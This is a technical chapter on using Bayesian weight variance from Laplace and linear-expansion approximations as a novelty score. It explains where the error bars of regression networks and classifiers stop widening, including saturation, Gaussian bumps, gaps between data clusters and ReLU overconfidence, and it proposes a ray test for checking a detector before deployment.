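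### Density in a model made of bins

The relation to density is easiest to derive when the basis functions do not overlap. We divide the input space into bins and let φᵢ be 1 inside bin i and 0 everywhere else. If nᵢ training points fall in bin i, the Hessian is diagonal with entries α + nᵢ/σ², and the weight variance anywhere in the bin is

1 / (α + nᵢ/σ²)

When the bin holds enough data for α not to matter, this becomes σ²/nᵢ, the usual variance of an average of nᵢ independent measurements. The model's prediction in each bin is the average of the targets there.

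A histogram estimates the density in a bin of volume vᵢ as p̂ = nᵢ/(Nvᵢ). Substituting for nᵢ gives

weight variance = σ² / (N p̂(x) vᵢ)

When the bins are equal in size, halving the data density in a bin doubles the variance of its weight. An empty bin keeps its prior variance of 1/α, however much data the other bins contain. This is ideal for detecting novel inputs, but it happens because the model estimates each bin's weight only from the data in that bin. With ten input variables, nearly all the bins would be empty.

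### The general relation

When the basis functions overlap, the prediction at x is still a sum of the training targets, each multiplied by a coefficient kₙ(x). The targets have independent noise, so if we ignore the prior, the weight variance is σ² Σₙ kₙ(x)². For a large training set, Williams and colleagues replace the coefficients with a smooth function K(x; z), the effective kernel, which describes how strongly the target at z influences the prediction at x. The weight variance is then approximately

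(σ²/N) ∫ K(x; z)² / p(z) dz

If the kernel is a narrow peak around x, the density hardly changes across it, and we can replace p(z) with p(x):

weight variance ≈ σ² / (N p(x) V(x)), where 1/V(x) = ∫ K(x; z)² dz

V(x) measures the volume the kernel covers, which is about 3.5s for a one-dimensional Gaussian kernel with standard deviation s. The product N p(x) V(x) is therefore roughly the number of training points near enough to x to affect the prediction, and it corresponds to nᵢ in the bin model.

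This derivation assumes that there is enough data near x to outweigh the prior, that the kernel is narrower than the distance over which the density changes, and that the noise is the same everywhere. Even then, the weight variance is inversely proportional to the density only if V(x) is about the same at every input.

When the kernel is wide, the weight variance can be small even where there are no data, as ordinary linear regression shows. Suppose we fit a straight line to 50 training records from an engine at idle and 50 at full load, coded as x = −2 and x = 2. The weight variance is σ²(1/100 + x²/400), so at half load (x = 0), where there are no data, it is half what it is at idle or full load. All 100 records help determine the line's height in the middle, so the estimate there is precise if the true relation is a straight line.

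Park and Blei (2023) show in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* that the weight variance in linear regression always follows a single Gaussian fitted to the inputs, which they present as desirable. It is desirable if the inputs form one cluster, but it fails for the engine, whose inputs form two, because a single Gaussian fitted to two clusters is highest between them.

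### The experiments

Williams and colleagues tested the relation on a problem with one input, drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. The data were dense around −2 and 1, and sparse around −0.5 and 3. They trained three linear models on 1,000 points, using Gaussian, sigmoid and polynomial basis functions. Each had 16 basis functions and a constant term. They also trained a perceptron with two hidden units on 200 points from a sine curve, with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

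For all four models, a plot of the inverse weight variance against x closely resembled the data density. For the model with Gaussian basis functions, a plot of the log inverse density against the log weight variance gave points close to a line of slope 1, as the relation predicts, especially where the density was high. V(x) was also roughly constant in those regions.

The effective kernels show why the agreement was worse elsewhere. At x = −2 and x = 1, each kernel had one strong, narrow peak. At x = −0.5 and x = 3, the kernels were much wider and oscillated, so the predictions there depended on targets from a wide range of inputs. At x = 3, the kernel was largest over the dense regions, not around 3 itself. The density changes considerably across these wide kernels, which invalidates the step that replaces p(z) with p(x).

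Other experiments gave similar results, including one with a perceptron that learned a function of two inputs. These results are good evidence that the relation can hold in a small multilayer network, where the derivation does not strictly apply, but weak evidence for novelty detection, because the experiments used at most two inputs and compared variance with density mainly in regions that contained data.

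### How strongly the variance responds to density

More recent theory suggests that the response can be much weaker than 1/p(x). Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, studied the leverage score, which statisticians use to measure how much an observation influences a fitted model. Apart from a constant factor, it has the same formula as the weight variance. They considered priors whose covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs, and let the influence of the prior shrink towards zero. For a broad class of these priors, the score is then proportional to

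p(x)^−(1 − d/2s)

where d is the number of inputs and s, which must exceed d/2, increases with the smoothness of the functions the prior favours.

For very smooth functions the exponent is close to −1. For the rougher functions implied by the covariance exp(−‖x − x′‖), it is −1/(d + 1). For these rougher functions, a thousandfold drop in density multiplies the score by 32 with one input but by only 1.9 with ten. The general relation explains the difference, because the effective kernel widens where data are sparse, so V(x) grows and offsets most of the fall in p(x).

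The theorem gives more reason to trust the method for inputs outside the support. As the amount of data grows, the weight variance shrinks towards zero inside the support but stays above a fixed fraction of the prior variance outside it. Pauwels and colleagues conjecture that their density result fails for the Gaussian covariance used in the length-scale example above. In their simulations with that covariance, a sudden change in density affected the score well beyond where it occurred.

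Mathematicians had already studied a version of the score based on polynomials, and they call its reciprocal the Christoffel function. *The empirical Christoffel function with applications in data analysis* (2017) applies this function to density estimation and outlier detection, and *CLOE* (2026) uses it to detect anomalies with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

### The average over the training points

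Williams and colleagues also derive the average weight variance over the N training inputs:

average weight variance = σ²γ / N

Here γ is the effective number of weights from MacKay's update rules. The result also holds for multilayer networks, provided we use the Laplace approximation and the Gauss-Newton form of the Hessian.

In the tanh example, σ² is 0.01, γ is 1.99 and N is 3, so the weight variance should average 0.0066. It is 0.0033 at x = 0 and 0.0083 at both −1 and 1, which gives that average. An engineer can use the same comparison to test code that computes error bars with the full matrix, since a mismatch indicates a mistake in the gradients, the Hessian or the inversion.

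The formula also shows that the weight variance is usually small. In a network with 200 effective weights and 10,000 training examples, the weight variance averages 2 per cent of the noise variance, which widens the typical error bar by only 1 per cent.

### How the noise hides the relation

Williams and colleagues point out that the inverse relation holds at best where data are dense, and that the noise variance is much larger than the weight variance there. The bin model shows the effect clearly. With α = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it gives these values:

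| Training points in the bin | Weight variance | Total error bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.00010 | 0.1005 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.10005 |

As the number of data points in a bin rises from one to 1,000, the weight variance falls by a factor of nearly 1,000, but the total error bar falls by less than a third. A plot of only the total error bar would look almost flat across all the bins that contained data.

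*Bayesian error bars for regression* (Qazaz, 1996) describes the weight variance as a finite-data effect that becomes negligible as the training set grows. Rosso and colleagues agree that it approaches a 1/N decline under the linear expansion of the network. But they found that the corresponding uncertainty in deep networks follows other power laws, and they argue that even large data sets typically do not make it negligible. Either way, the score's normal level depends on the size of the training set, so an alarm threshold chosen for one training set will not suit a much larger one.

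### Isolated training points

In the table, the weight variance falls most between an empty bin and a bin with one training point, by a factor of about 100. Suppose a single record from a faulty sensor remains in the training data by mistake. The density around it is extremely low, but the weight variance there is already below the noise variance. Any threshold high enough to accept every training input will also accept new inputs close to this one, so the check may miss the same sensor fault when it happens again.

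The error bar is this narrow only because the model assumes the same noise everywhere, which Williams and colleagues warn against. If the noise variance at the isolated point were 1 instead of 0.01, r would be 1 and the weight variance would fall only to 0.5.

The input-dependent noise model of Bishop and Qazaz may not solve the problem. Their published test used noise that varied smoothly across the inputs and included no isolated point. A single observation cannot determine the noise level at such a point, so the estimate has to come from the noise model's prior or from data elsewhere. If the noise model assigns the isolated point the low noise of the dense region, the problem remains.

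It is easier to find these points before deployment. If v is the weight variance at a training input, then removing that input from the training set, with everything else fixed, would change it to

v / (1 − v/σ²)

This gives 1, the full prior variance, for the single point in the table, which shows that no other training data supports the prediction there. For a point in the bin with 100 others, the value barely changes. The calculation needs no retraining, so an engineer can run it on the whole training set and inspect the records with the highest values. These will include errors to delete and rare but genuine conditions that need more data.

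### Which variance to use as the score

The novelty score should be the weight variance, not the total error bar. If the noise variance is constant, both rank inputs the same way, but using the total makes it easy to choose a bad threshold. In the network with 200 effective weights, an alarm set to trigger when the error bar doubles would not go off until the weight variance reached about 150 times its average value.

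If the noise depends on the input, it can also change which inputs look most novel. Suppose one input lies in a dense but noisy region, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3 and a weight variance of 0.0001. Another lies in a sparse, quiet region, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight variance of 0.05. The total error bars are 0.30 and 0.24, so the first input looks more novel, although its weight variance is 500 times smaller. For this reason, D'Angelo and Henning use only the part of the error bar that comes from the weights.

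In *CLAPS*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict both the target and the noise in a problem with ten inputs, where a dense region and a sparse region had the same true noise level. Prediction intervals based on the learned noise alone were 4.4 times wider in the sparse region, and adding the last layer's weight variance hardly changed this ratio. The function had a local nonlinear feature near the sparse region, so the noise estimate probably absorbed the network's error there, as it did in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues. The result is therefore probably weaker evidence for the total than it first seems.

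The total error bar would have been a useful warning in that case, but only because the sparse region contained some training data from which the network could learn that its errors were large. Where there are no data, the network extrapolates the noise estimate, which may be low. An engineer should therefore base the novelty alarm on the weight variance and record the noise estimate separately, as a possible sign of a poor fit in regions the data cover.

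## Where the error bars stop widening

An alarm based on the weight variance works only if the variance is clearly higher for novel inputs than for familiar ones. But Williams and colleagues proved that extra data never raise the weight variance in a model that is linear in its weights, so in such a model it can't exceed the prior variance.

Trained networks have a similar ceiling. In the Gauss-Newton form, the Hessian A is αI plus a contribution from the data that cannot be negative in any direction. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, then at every input

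‖g(x)‖² / λ ≤ weight variance ≤ ‖g(x)‖² / α

where ‖g(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the output gradient. The right-hand side is the prior variance. Since α and λ are the same for every input, what happens far from the data depends on g(x). If the length of g(x) stays bounded, so does the error bar. If it grows without limit, the error bar does too, and if it shrinks to zero, only the noise remains.

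The table shows the total error bars of five models trained at the inputs −1, 0 and 1. As in the tanh example, α = 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. The Gaussian process in the last row has a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1.

| Features of the model | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and tanh(x) | 0.115 | 0.135 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
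| exp(−x²/2) | 0.125 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 and x | 0.115 | 0.135 | 0.241 | 0.715 | grows |
| 1, max(0, x) and max(0, −x) | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.370 | 1.330 | grows |
| Gaussian process | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.991 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The error bars at the training inputs all lie between 0.110 and 0.141. An engineer who checked only those inputs would have little reason to expect such different behaviour at x = 10.

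### Tanh units and layer normalization

A tanh unit saturates for large inputs, meaning its output levels off at +1 or −1, so the output gradient of a network built from such units tends to a constant. In the tanh example, the gradient tends to (1, 1), and the weight variance tends to 1/301 + 1/117.0 = 0.0119. The total error bar rises only from 0.135 at x = 1 to 0.148 as x goes to infinity.

Far from the data, the weight variance can be at most 2. On this plateau it stays well below that limit because the training point at x = 1 also largely determines the output at larger inputs.

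The height of the plateau also depends on which weights are treated as uncertain. Suppose training also sets the weight u in w₁ + w₂ tanh(ux), ending with w₂ = u = 1. The standard deviation due to the weights is still 0.091 at x = 1, the same as with u fixed, but far from the data it is 0.49 instead of 0.11. Freezing the input weights, as the last-layer shortcut does, can therefore lower the plateau by a factor of four or more without visibly changing the error bars at the edge of the data.

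The error bar can also rise to a peak outside the data and then fall. A tanh unit's output is sensitive to its input weights where the unit's curve is steep, and almost insensitive to them where it is flat. Suppose a network consists of a constant plus one unit, v tanh(ux + b), and training on the same three inputs ends with v = u = 1 and b = −3. The curve is then steepest at x = 3, beyond the data. The standard deviation due to the weights is 0.08 at x = 1, peaks at about 2.7 near x = 3.2, and falls toward 1.4 as x increases further. With an alarm threshold of 2, the system would flag an input at x = 3 but accept one at x = 30.

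Other components can cause saturation too. Layer normalization, which is common in modern networks, rescales the activities in a layer to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in the limit of infinite width, one such layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps ‖g(x)‖² below a fixed constant at every input. Without it, ‖g(x)‖² grows without limit in infinitely wide networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input.

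They aimed to stop predictions from exploding. In their tests on one-dimensional data, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the outputs of networks with layer normalization quickly levelled off. Where the layer normalization was placed in the network made little difference. They did not compute error bars, but the inequality above implies that a bounded gradient bounds the error bar. An engineer who adds layer normalization to make a controller's output safer may therefore make novel inputs harder to detect from its error bars.

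### Gaussian bumps

Some models use features that are large near a centre and shrink towards zero with distance. Far from every centre, the output gradient approaches zero, and so does the weight variance. With the single feature exp(−x²/2), the total error bar falls from 0.125 at x = 0 to 0.100 far away, where only the noise remains. This is worse than saturation because a novel input gets a lower score than any training input, so no upper threshold can flag it.

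Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, analysed this problem in a popular model of the time. The relevance vector machine usually starts with a Gaussian bump on every training point, and training removes most of them. On a set of Boston house prices with 13 inputs, it kept an average of 27 out of about 455. The paper traces the narrow error bars to the prior, under which the function cannot vary anywhere the model has no bumps, so the error bars there are narrow even before any targets are used.

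Features that grow with distance do not always fix this. They also tried log(1 + ‖x − xⱼ‖²), which has no upper limit, but in their plots the error bars still failed to widen away from the data. A model with M features has only M adjustable weights, so M well-placed measurements determine the function everywhere. By the inequality above, the variance must eventually grow as these features grow. But a logarithm grows slowly and λ may be large, so the widening may start too far from the data to be useful.

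### ReLU networks

In ReLU networks, the error bars keep widening along a straight line leading away from the data. The network's output is made of a finite number of flat pieces, so beyond some distance the line stays within one piece. There, the output and each entry of g(x) are linear functions of position, so the weight variance grows with the square of the distance and the corresponding standard deviation grows linearly. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) used this argument to study classifiers.

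The error bar may not grow in some directions. If every unit in a layer switches off along one of them, the output no longer depends on the input, and the error bar is flat. This is unlikely in a wide network but quite possible in one with only a few units. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* points out that the output also grows linearly, so the error bar tends to a fixed fraction of the output. This matters most for classifiers, which the next section covers.

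According to D'Angelo and Henning, the prior variance of an infinitely wide ReLU network, which sets the ceiling on its error bars, depends on the input's distance from the origin, not from the data. If a camera fails and sends an image of zeros, the input is at the origin, where the ceiling is lowest. Engineers often shift their inputs so that the origin is the average of the training data, but that average can itself be a combination of readings that never occurs.

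### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process directly specifies the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs, without using weights. The covariance is called stationary if it depends only on the difference between the inputs. The prior variance is then the same everywhere. For the usual choices, the covariance also falls to zero with distance, so inputs far from the training data keep their full prior variance. In the table, the error bar is already 0.991 at x = 3, about seven times its value at x = 1.

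D'Angelo and Henning explain why this suits novelty detection. The variance at x is the constant prior variance minus a weighted sum of the covariances between x and the training points. With a Gaussian covariance, this sum resembles an estimate of the data density p(x) made by placing a small bump on each training point, so the variance is roughly a constant minus p(x). They warn that this resemblance will probably get much worse as the number of inputs grows.

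Gaussian processes and models built from Gaussian bumps are closely related, but their error bars behave in opposite ways. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela show that a model with bumps spread evenly over the whole input space becomes a Gaussian process with a stationary Gaussian covariance as the number of bumps goes to infinity. A model with finitely many bumps gives no variance where there are no bumps. D'Angelo and Henning found intermediate behaviour in infinitely wide networks of bumps whose centres have a Gaussian prior. The error bars were good in the middle of the input space but shrank towards the edges, where centres are rare.

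### Three different faults

Suppose the true relation in the tanh example is t = x and the three targets happen to be exact. The model fits them almost perfectly, with an output of 0.99 at x = 1. At x = 10 its output is 1.30, but the true value is 10. The error is 8.7, about 59 times the error bar of 0.148.

A model with features 1 and x would have done much better. Trained on the same data, it outputs 9.95 at x = 10, and the standard deviation due to the weights is 0.71. But if the true relation levels off like the tanh curve, the straight-line model would be wrong by about 12 error bars there. Both models fit the three data points almost equally well, so we cannot use the data to choose between them.

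One cause of these failures is that the tanh model's score is flat, so it cannot distinguish x = 3 from x = 300. Another is that each model has the wrong form for one of the two true relations, and the error bar does not account for this. Collecting more data at −1, 0 and 1 would make the second problem worse. The tanh model's error bar at x = 10 would shrink towards 0.100 while the error stayed at 8.7, which is 87 times that limit.

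The faults also affect a novelty check differently. When the straight-line model is wrong by 12 error bars, its interval is useless, but its weight variance is 60 times higher at x = 10 than at x = 1, so a reasonable threshold would catch the input and the system would reject the bad prediction. In the tanh model, the variance is only 1.4 times higher. A novelty check can work with the wrong model if its score rises enough, but a prediction interval also needs the right model.

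The remaining fault is using the Taylor expansion when the weights are too uncertain for it to be accurate. This did not affect the example because both models are linear in their weights.

### When the linear expansion breaks down

The expansion replaces the network's output with a linear function of the weights. This is accurate if the plausible weights all lie close to the trained ones, where the output is nearly linear. The data keep the weights close to their trained values in some directions. In other directions the weights can vary as much as the prior allows, and those directions may affect the output only at novel inputs.

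For example, a single unit might compute tanh(ux), where u has a trained value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At x = 5 the derivative of the output with respect to u is 5 × 0.00018 = 0.0009, so the expansion gives an error bar of 0.0005 before noise. But some plausible values of u are close to zero or negative, and for these the output is near 0 or −1 instead of +1. Averaging exactly over the Gaussian gives a standard deviation of about 0.26, more than 500 times larger. The expansion's error bar is too small because it uses only the slope at u = 1, where the curve is nearly flat.

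It can also give an error bar that is too wide. In the earlier example with a peak at x = 3.2, uncertainty in u and b alone gives a standard deviation of 2.5 there. But with v fixed at 1, the unit's output must lie between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 1. This mistake does no harm in a novelty alarm, but it makes the interval meaningless.

The approximation may still do well on small problems. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* compares the linear expansion with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws weights from the actual posterior. The variances from the two methods had a correlation of 1.00 on a linear regression problem and 0.93 on a nonlinear one. On the nonlinear problem, the two methods' rankings of the inputs by variance had a correlation of 0.97. Both problems were artificial, and good agreement on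 them does not guarantee good agreement for a large network on inputs far from its training data.

Better computation would not prevent saturation either. D'Angelo and Henning used exact calculations for infinitely wide networks and careful sampling for finite ones, and the two methods gave similar patterns of uncertainty for each architecture. In the tanh unit above, even the exact standard deviation of 0.26 is bounded, because the output stays between −1 and 1 for every value of u.

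### Gaps between clusters

Error bars can also be too narrow between two clusters of data. In the earlier engine example, a straight line fitted to 50 records at idle (x = −2) and 50 at full load (x = 2) had its lowest weight variance at half load, where there are no records.

Unlike a straight line, a model that can bend in the gap has much wider error bars there than at the clusters. With the features 1, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the slope can change at half load. If α is 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, the weight variance is 0.0002 at both clusters and 0.67 in the middle. The records fix the output at the clusters but leave it free to rise or fall between them. A ReLU network with no bends in the gap would act like the straight line.

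This wide error bar depends entirely on correlations between the weights. If the constant goes up, the two slopes must go down for the output to pass through both clusters. When we keep only the diagonal of the Hessian, the weight variance is 0.0003 at the clusters and 0.0001 in the middle, so the check ranks half load as the most familiar condition.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) proved in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that this always happens in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed input weights and independent output weights. The output variance of such a network is a sum of terms, each one an output weight's variance times the square of a unit's activity. Each term is a convex function of the input, meaning that between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. The sum is also convex, so the variance in a gap in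 the training data cannot exceed the larger of the values at the gap's two sides. A diagonal Laplace approximation on the last layer of such a network has this form.

They also tested mean-field variational inference, a popular method that fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. They trained networks with 50 tanh units on noisy samples of a sine wave, grouped in two clusters. The mean-field error bars were about as wide in the gap between the clusters as at the data. Error bars from the linear expansion with a full covariance matrix and from a careful sampling method widened in the gap.

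In a test on real data, the records of standard regression data sets were sorted by each input in turn, and networks were trained on the outer two-thirds and tested on the middle third. On two of the data sets, one on energy use in buildings and one on naval propulsion, both the mean-field networks and ordinary trained networks made severely overconfident predictions. The linear expansion avoided this without doing worse on the usual random splits. On three others, an ordinary network did about as well as the Bayesian methods, so a gap in the training data does not always cause trouble.

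These results are some of the best evidence for the Taylor-expansion method, but they come from networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units. Foong and colleagues used only tanh units with this method because ReLU units caused problems with the linear expansion. One likely reason is that the derivative of a ReLU unit's output with respect to its input weights jumps when the unit switches on, so the error bar can jump too.

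Similar failures occur with several inputs. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compares error bars along the line between the centres of pairs of data clusters in a five-input space. An exact calculation for infinitely wide networks gave wider error bars between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout, which switches off random units to see how much the output varies, often gave narrower ones. Park and Blei show a similar plot for a two-layer network, where several popular methods give flat or collapsed error bars in the empty region around the origin.

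Even with exact inference, error bars may not widen enough in a gap in the training data if the prior is unsuitable. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) compares models trained on data from two concentric rings. Only a Gaussian process with a stationary Gaussian covariance was uncertain enough at the centre and between the rings to detect novel inputs there. Finite and infinitely wide ReLU networks were not, which is consistent with their prior variance being lowest at the origin.

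The last-layer shortcut makes gaps harder to reason about because the error bar depends on where an input lands among the hidden activities. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) illustrates this with a two-feature network. The training points lie along a straight line in feature space, but inputs between them can land off that line. The network is then extrapolating, even though those inputs are inside the convex hull of the training data. The predictions were reasonable, but the error bars were too narrow.

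### Novel inputs that are not farther out

The results for ReLU networks describe inputs whose distance from the origin grows without limit. Novel images cannot get arbitrarily far from it because pixel values have a fixed range. A photograph of an unfamiliar object may be no farther from the origin than the training images, and in that case the linear growth of the error bar does not help detect it.

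The signal inside the network may get weaker as inputs become more unusual. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then rotated the test images or added noise. The more they distorted the images, the smaller the activities in the later layers became. The outputs drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. This drift appeared across eight data sets of images and text, but not for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

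A constant prediction may be cautious, and so less dangerous than a wild extrapolation. But if the last hidden layer's activities shrink, the maximum size of a last-layer error bar shrinks too, because g(x) consists of those activities plus a constant. Kang and colleagues did not compute weight variances, so we do not know how often the error bars themselves would shrink. They also found that the activities for novel images pointed more in directions that have little effect on the next layer's output. If the training data also varied little in those directions, the weight variance could rise despite the smaller activities.

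The hidden layers may also remove the information needed to detect a novel input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The hidden activities for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, since training had never required the network to tell them apart. A standard measure of distance between activities ranked a dog as more novel than a familiar image only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did not test last-layer error bars, but those are computed from the same activities, so the overlap would affect them too.

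D'Angelo and Henning found a related problem with a ReLU network of infinite width, for which they could calculate the uncertainty exactly. They trained it to separate pairs of handwritten digits. Some images of clothing had much lower uncertainty than some unseen images of the digits it was trained on. Such mistakes can therefore occur even when the inference is exact. The example does not show how common they are, because D'Angelo and Henning deliberately picked the most extreme cases.

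### What a flat score can still detect

Error bars can still widen outside the support. They become much wider there for three models in the table, and Foong and colleagues found the same for small tanh networks in gaps in the data. The theorem by Pauwels and colleagues on inputs outside the support gives a more general reason for optimism.

Saturation by itself need not be a problem, because an alarm only has to separate familiar inputs from novel ones, not rank the novel ones by distance. The Gaussian process in the table saturates completely, but its weight variance is 0.01 at the training inputs and 1 far from them. A threshold of 0.1 would catch everything far from the data, and its exact value would hardly matter.

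Even the tanh model could work as a detector. Its highest weight variance at a training input is 0.0083, and its plateau is at 0.0119. A threshold of 0.010 would flag every input beyond ±1.39, including x = 10, where the prediction was badly wrong. However, the margin is very small. A threshold of 0.012 would never trigger, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Errors from an approximate Hessian could also easily obscure the plateau.

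The check's usefulness therefore depends on how high the plateau is compared with the scores of familiar inputs. If the plateau is ten or a hundred times higher than nearly all of them, the check can detect distant inputs but cannot measure how distant they are. If the plateau is only slightly higher than those scores, or lower, the engineer needs a different model or a separate check. When the plateau is high, a large error bar there mostly reflects α, the prior precision, and is not an estimate of the likely error.

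### The ray test

An engineer can find most of these problems before deployment by moving inputs outward along straight lines and plotting the score. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit*, Kristiadi and colleagues similarly multiplied each test input in a small classification problem by a growing factor and plotted the classifier's confidence, which settled at a constant after a finite distance.

For a regression network, we first rescale the inputs so that each has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. We then choose a starting point x₀ and a direction d of length 1, and compute the weight variance at x₀ + s·d for s from 0 to perhaps 100. The starting points should include the centre of the data and several points near its edge. The directions should include increasing and decreasing each sensor's reading on its own, and some random combinations. If engineers know how a sensor fails,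 for example by sticking at its maximum, they should add lines that lead to the readings it would give.

It helps to plot three other things on the same axes:

- the highest weight variance on held-out familiar data, which shows whether the score rises far enough to be useful
- the ceiling ‖g(x)‖²/α, which shows how far the training data reduce the variance at each point
- the network's output, which shows whether the prediction is running away while the score stays flat.

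A score that climbs well above the familiar range and stays there passes, whether or not it levels off. If it levels off within the familiar range, the check will miss distant inputs in that direction. Comparing the score with its ceiling helps find the cause. If the ceiling is also low, the architecture or the prior prevents a wide error bar. If the ceiling is much higher, as in the tanh example, the error bar stays narrow because the model applies what it learned from the data to inputs far from that data. A score that rises and then falls back may catch moderate sensor faults but miss severe ones.

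If the engineer approximates the Hessian, the plots should use the same approximation, because the deployed check will. Repeating a few plots with the full matrix, on a smaller version of the network if necessary, shows how much the approximation contributes to the problem. The engineer can also test whether the linear expansion breaks down by drawing weights from the Gaussian and comparing the spread of the actual outputs with the error bar. If the two differ greatly, neither is safe to use as an interval. The comparison doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because the Gaussian may also describe the weights poorly.

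Outward lines never cross the gaps in the data, so the engineer should also plot the score along lines that join different clusters. Distant points are impossible for images, so gradually rotating familiar images, blurring them or adding noise to them is a better test than moving along an outward line.

No set of lines can cover an input space with many dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning suggest instead generating inputs to which the model gives low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. In the tanh example with a threshold of 0.010, this search would return only inputs between −1.39 and 1.39. With the single Gaussian bump, it would return almost any input, and the engineer would see that the novelty check accepts inputs unlike any in the training data.

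## When the network is a classifier

The last step in a classifier converts its raw output into a probability between 0 and 1, so the error bar on the raw output can keep widening while the probability stays close to 1. An alarm based only on the probability can then miss inputs that an alarm based on the error bar would have caught.

### From the raw output to a probability

With two classes, the network computes a raw output m, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function turns it into the probability of the first class:

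sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

An output of 0 gives 0.5, and an output of 4 gives 0.982. The network's confidence is the larger of the two class probabilities.

As in regression, the Taylor expansion gives a Gaussian for the raw output, with mean m and weight variance v = g(x)ᵀA⁻¹g(x). We add no noise variance, because the probability already describes how often the labels vary. To allow for the uncertain weights, we average the sigmoid over this Gaussian. MacKay applied this averaging to networks in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992) and called its effect moderation, because it moves the probability towards one half.

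The average has no exact formula. However, the sigmoid has nearly the same shape as the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian with variance 8/π, and the average of that function over another Gaussian does have one. Making this substitution, then switching back to the sigmoid, gives

probability ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

If m is 4, the probability is 0.982 when v is 0, 0.858 when v is 10, and 0.653 when v is 100.

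Kristiadi and colleagues point out that this formula never changes the predicted class, since dividing m by a positive number cannot change its sign. An engineer can therefore add the averaging to a trained two-class network without losing accuracy.

With more than two classes, the network has one raw output per class, and the softmax function replaces the sigmoid. Softmax takes the exponential of each output and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The matching approximation divides each class's output by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of that output, so the predicted class can change if the variances differ.

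### How little confident examples count

The Hessian also changes. In regression, every training example adds β g(x)g(x)ᵀ to it. In a two-class network, p(1 − p) replaces β, where p is the trained network's predicted probability for that example. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A confidently classified example hardly constrains the weights, because moving its raw output from 5 to 6 barely improves the fit.

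We can see the effect in the earlier model made of bins, with α = 1. The weight variance is 1 for an empty bin and 0.004 for a bin with 1,000 examples split evenly between the classes. If all 1,000 belong to the same class, training raises the raw output to about 5.2, which makes p 0.995 and the variance 0.16. With ten examples of one class, the variance is 0.42, and with a million it is 0.08.

In this model, an empty bin has only six times the variance of a bin with 1,000 unambiguous examples. With regression targets and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the same comparison gave a factor of about 100,000. The figures will differ in a real network, where examples in different regions share weights, but a classifier's weight variance may still separate novel inputs from familiar ones much less sharply than a regression network's. It may also be lower in an ambiguous region than in an unambiguous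 one with the same number of examples, which would make the ambiguous region look more familiar.

### Why ordinary ReLU classifiers become certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor takes it far from the data, where an ordinary ReLU classifier gives one class a probability as close to 1 as we like.

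As with the error bars of ReLU networks, the proof relies on a ray from the origin eventually staying within one flat piece of the output. This must happen because there are finitely many pieces, each covering a convex region, and a straight line cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it. In that outermost region, every class's raw output is a linear function of distance. The gap between the fastest-rising output and the others therefore grows steadily, and the softmax turns this growing gap into a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. If there are two classes and the gap grows by 1 for each unit of distance, the other class's probability is about 0.00005 after ten units.

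The theorem assumes that no two classes have outputs with identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption, unless its output is constant. The theorem applies to "almost any" input, except those on the rare rays along which two classes' outputs tie for the fastest rise.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not prevent the problem. It divides every raw output by a constant, usually chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 halves the largest output's lead over the others, so the network reaches the same confidence farther from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the network assigns high confidence to these distant inputs.

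Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite result for a classifier built from Gaussian bumps with no constant term. Far from the training points, all its raw outputs approach zero, so the classes become equally probable. Suppose there are two classes, each bump has the form exp(−r²) at distance r from its training point, and the absolute differences between the two classes' coefficients add up to 10. Then both probabilities are within 0.01 of one half at any input more than 2.5 units from every training point. The weight variance still shrinks to zero far from the training points, as it does in regression, but an alarm for low confidence would detect these inputs.

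### What uncertainty in the weights changes

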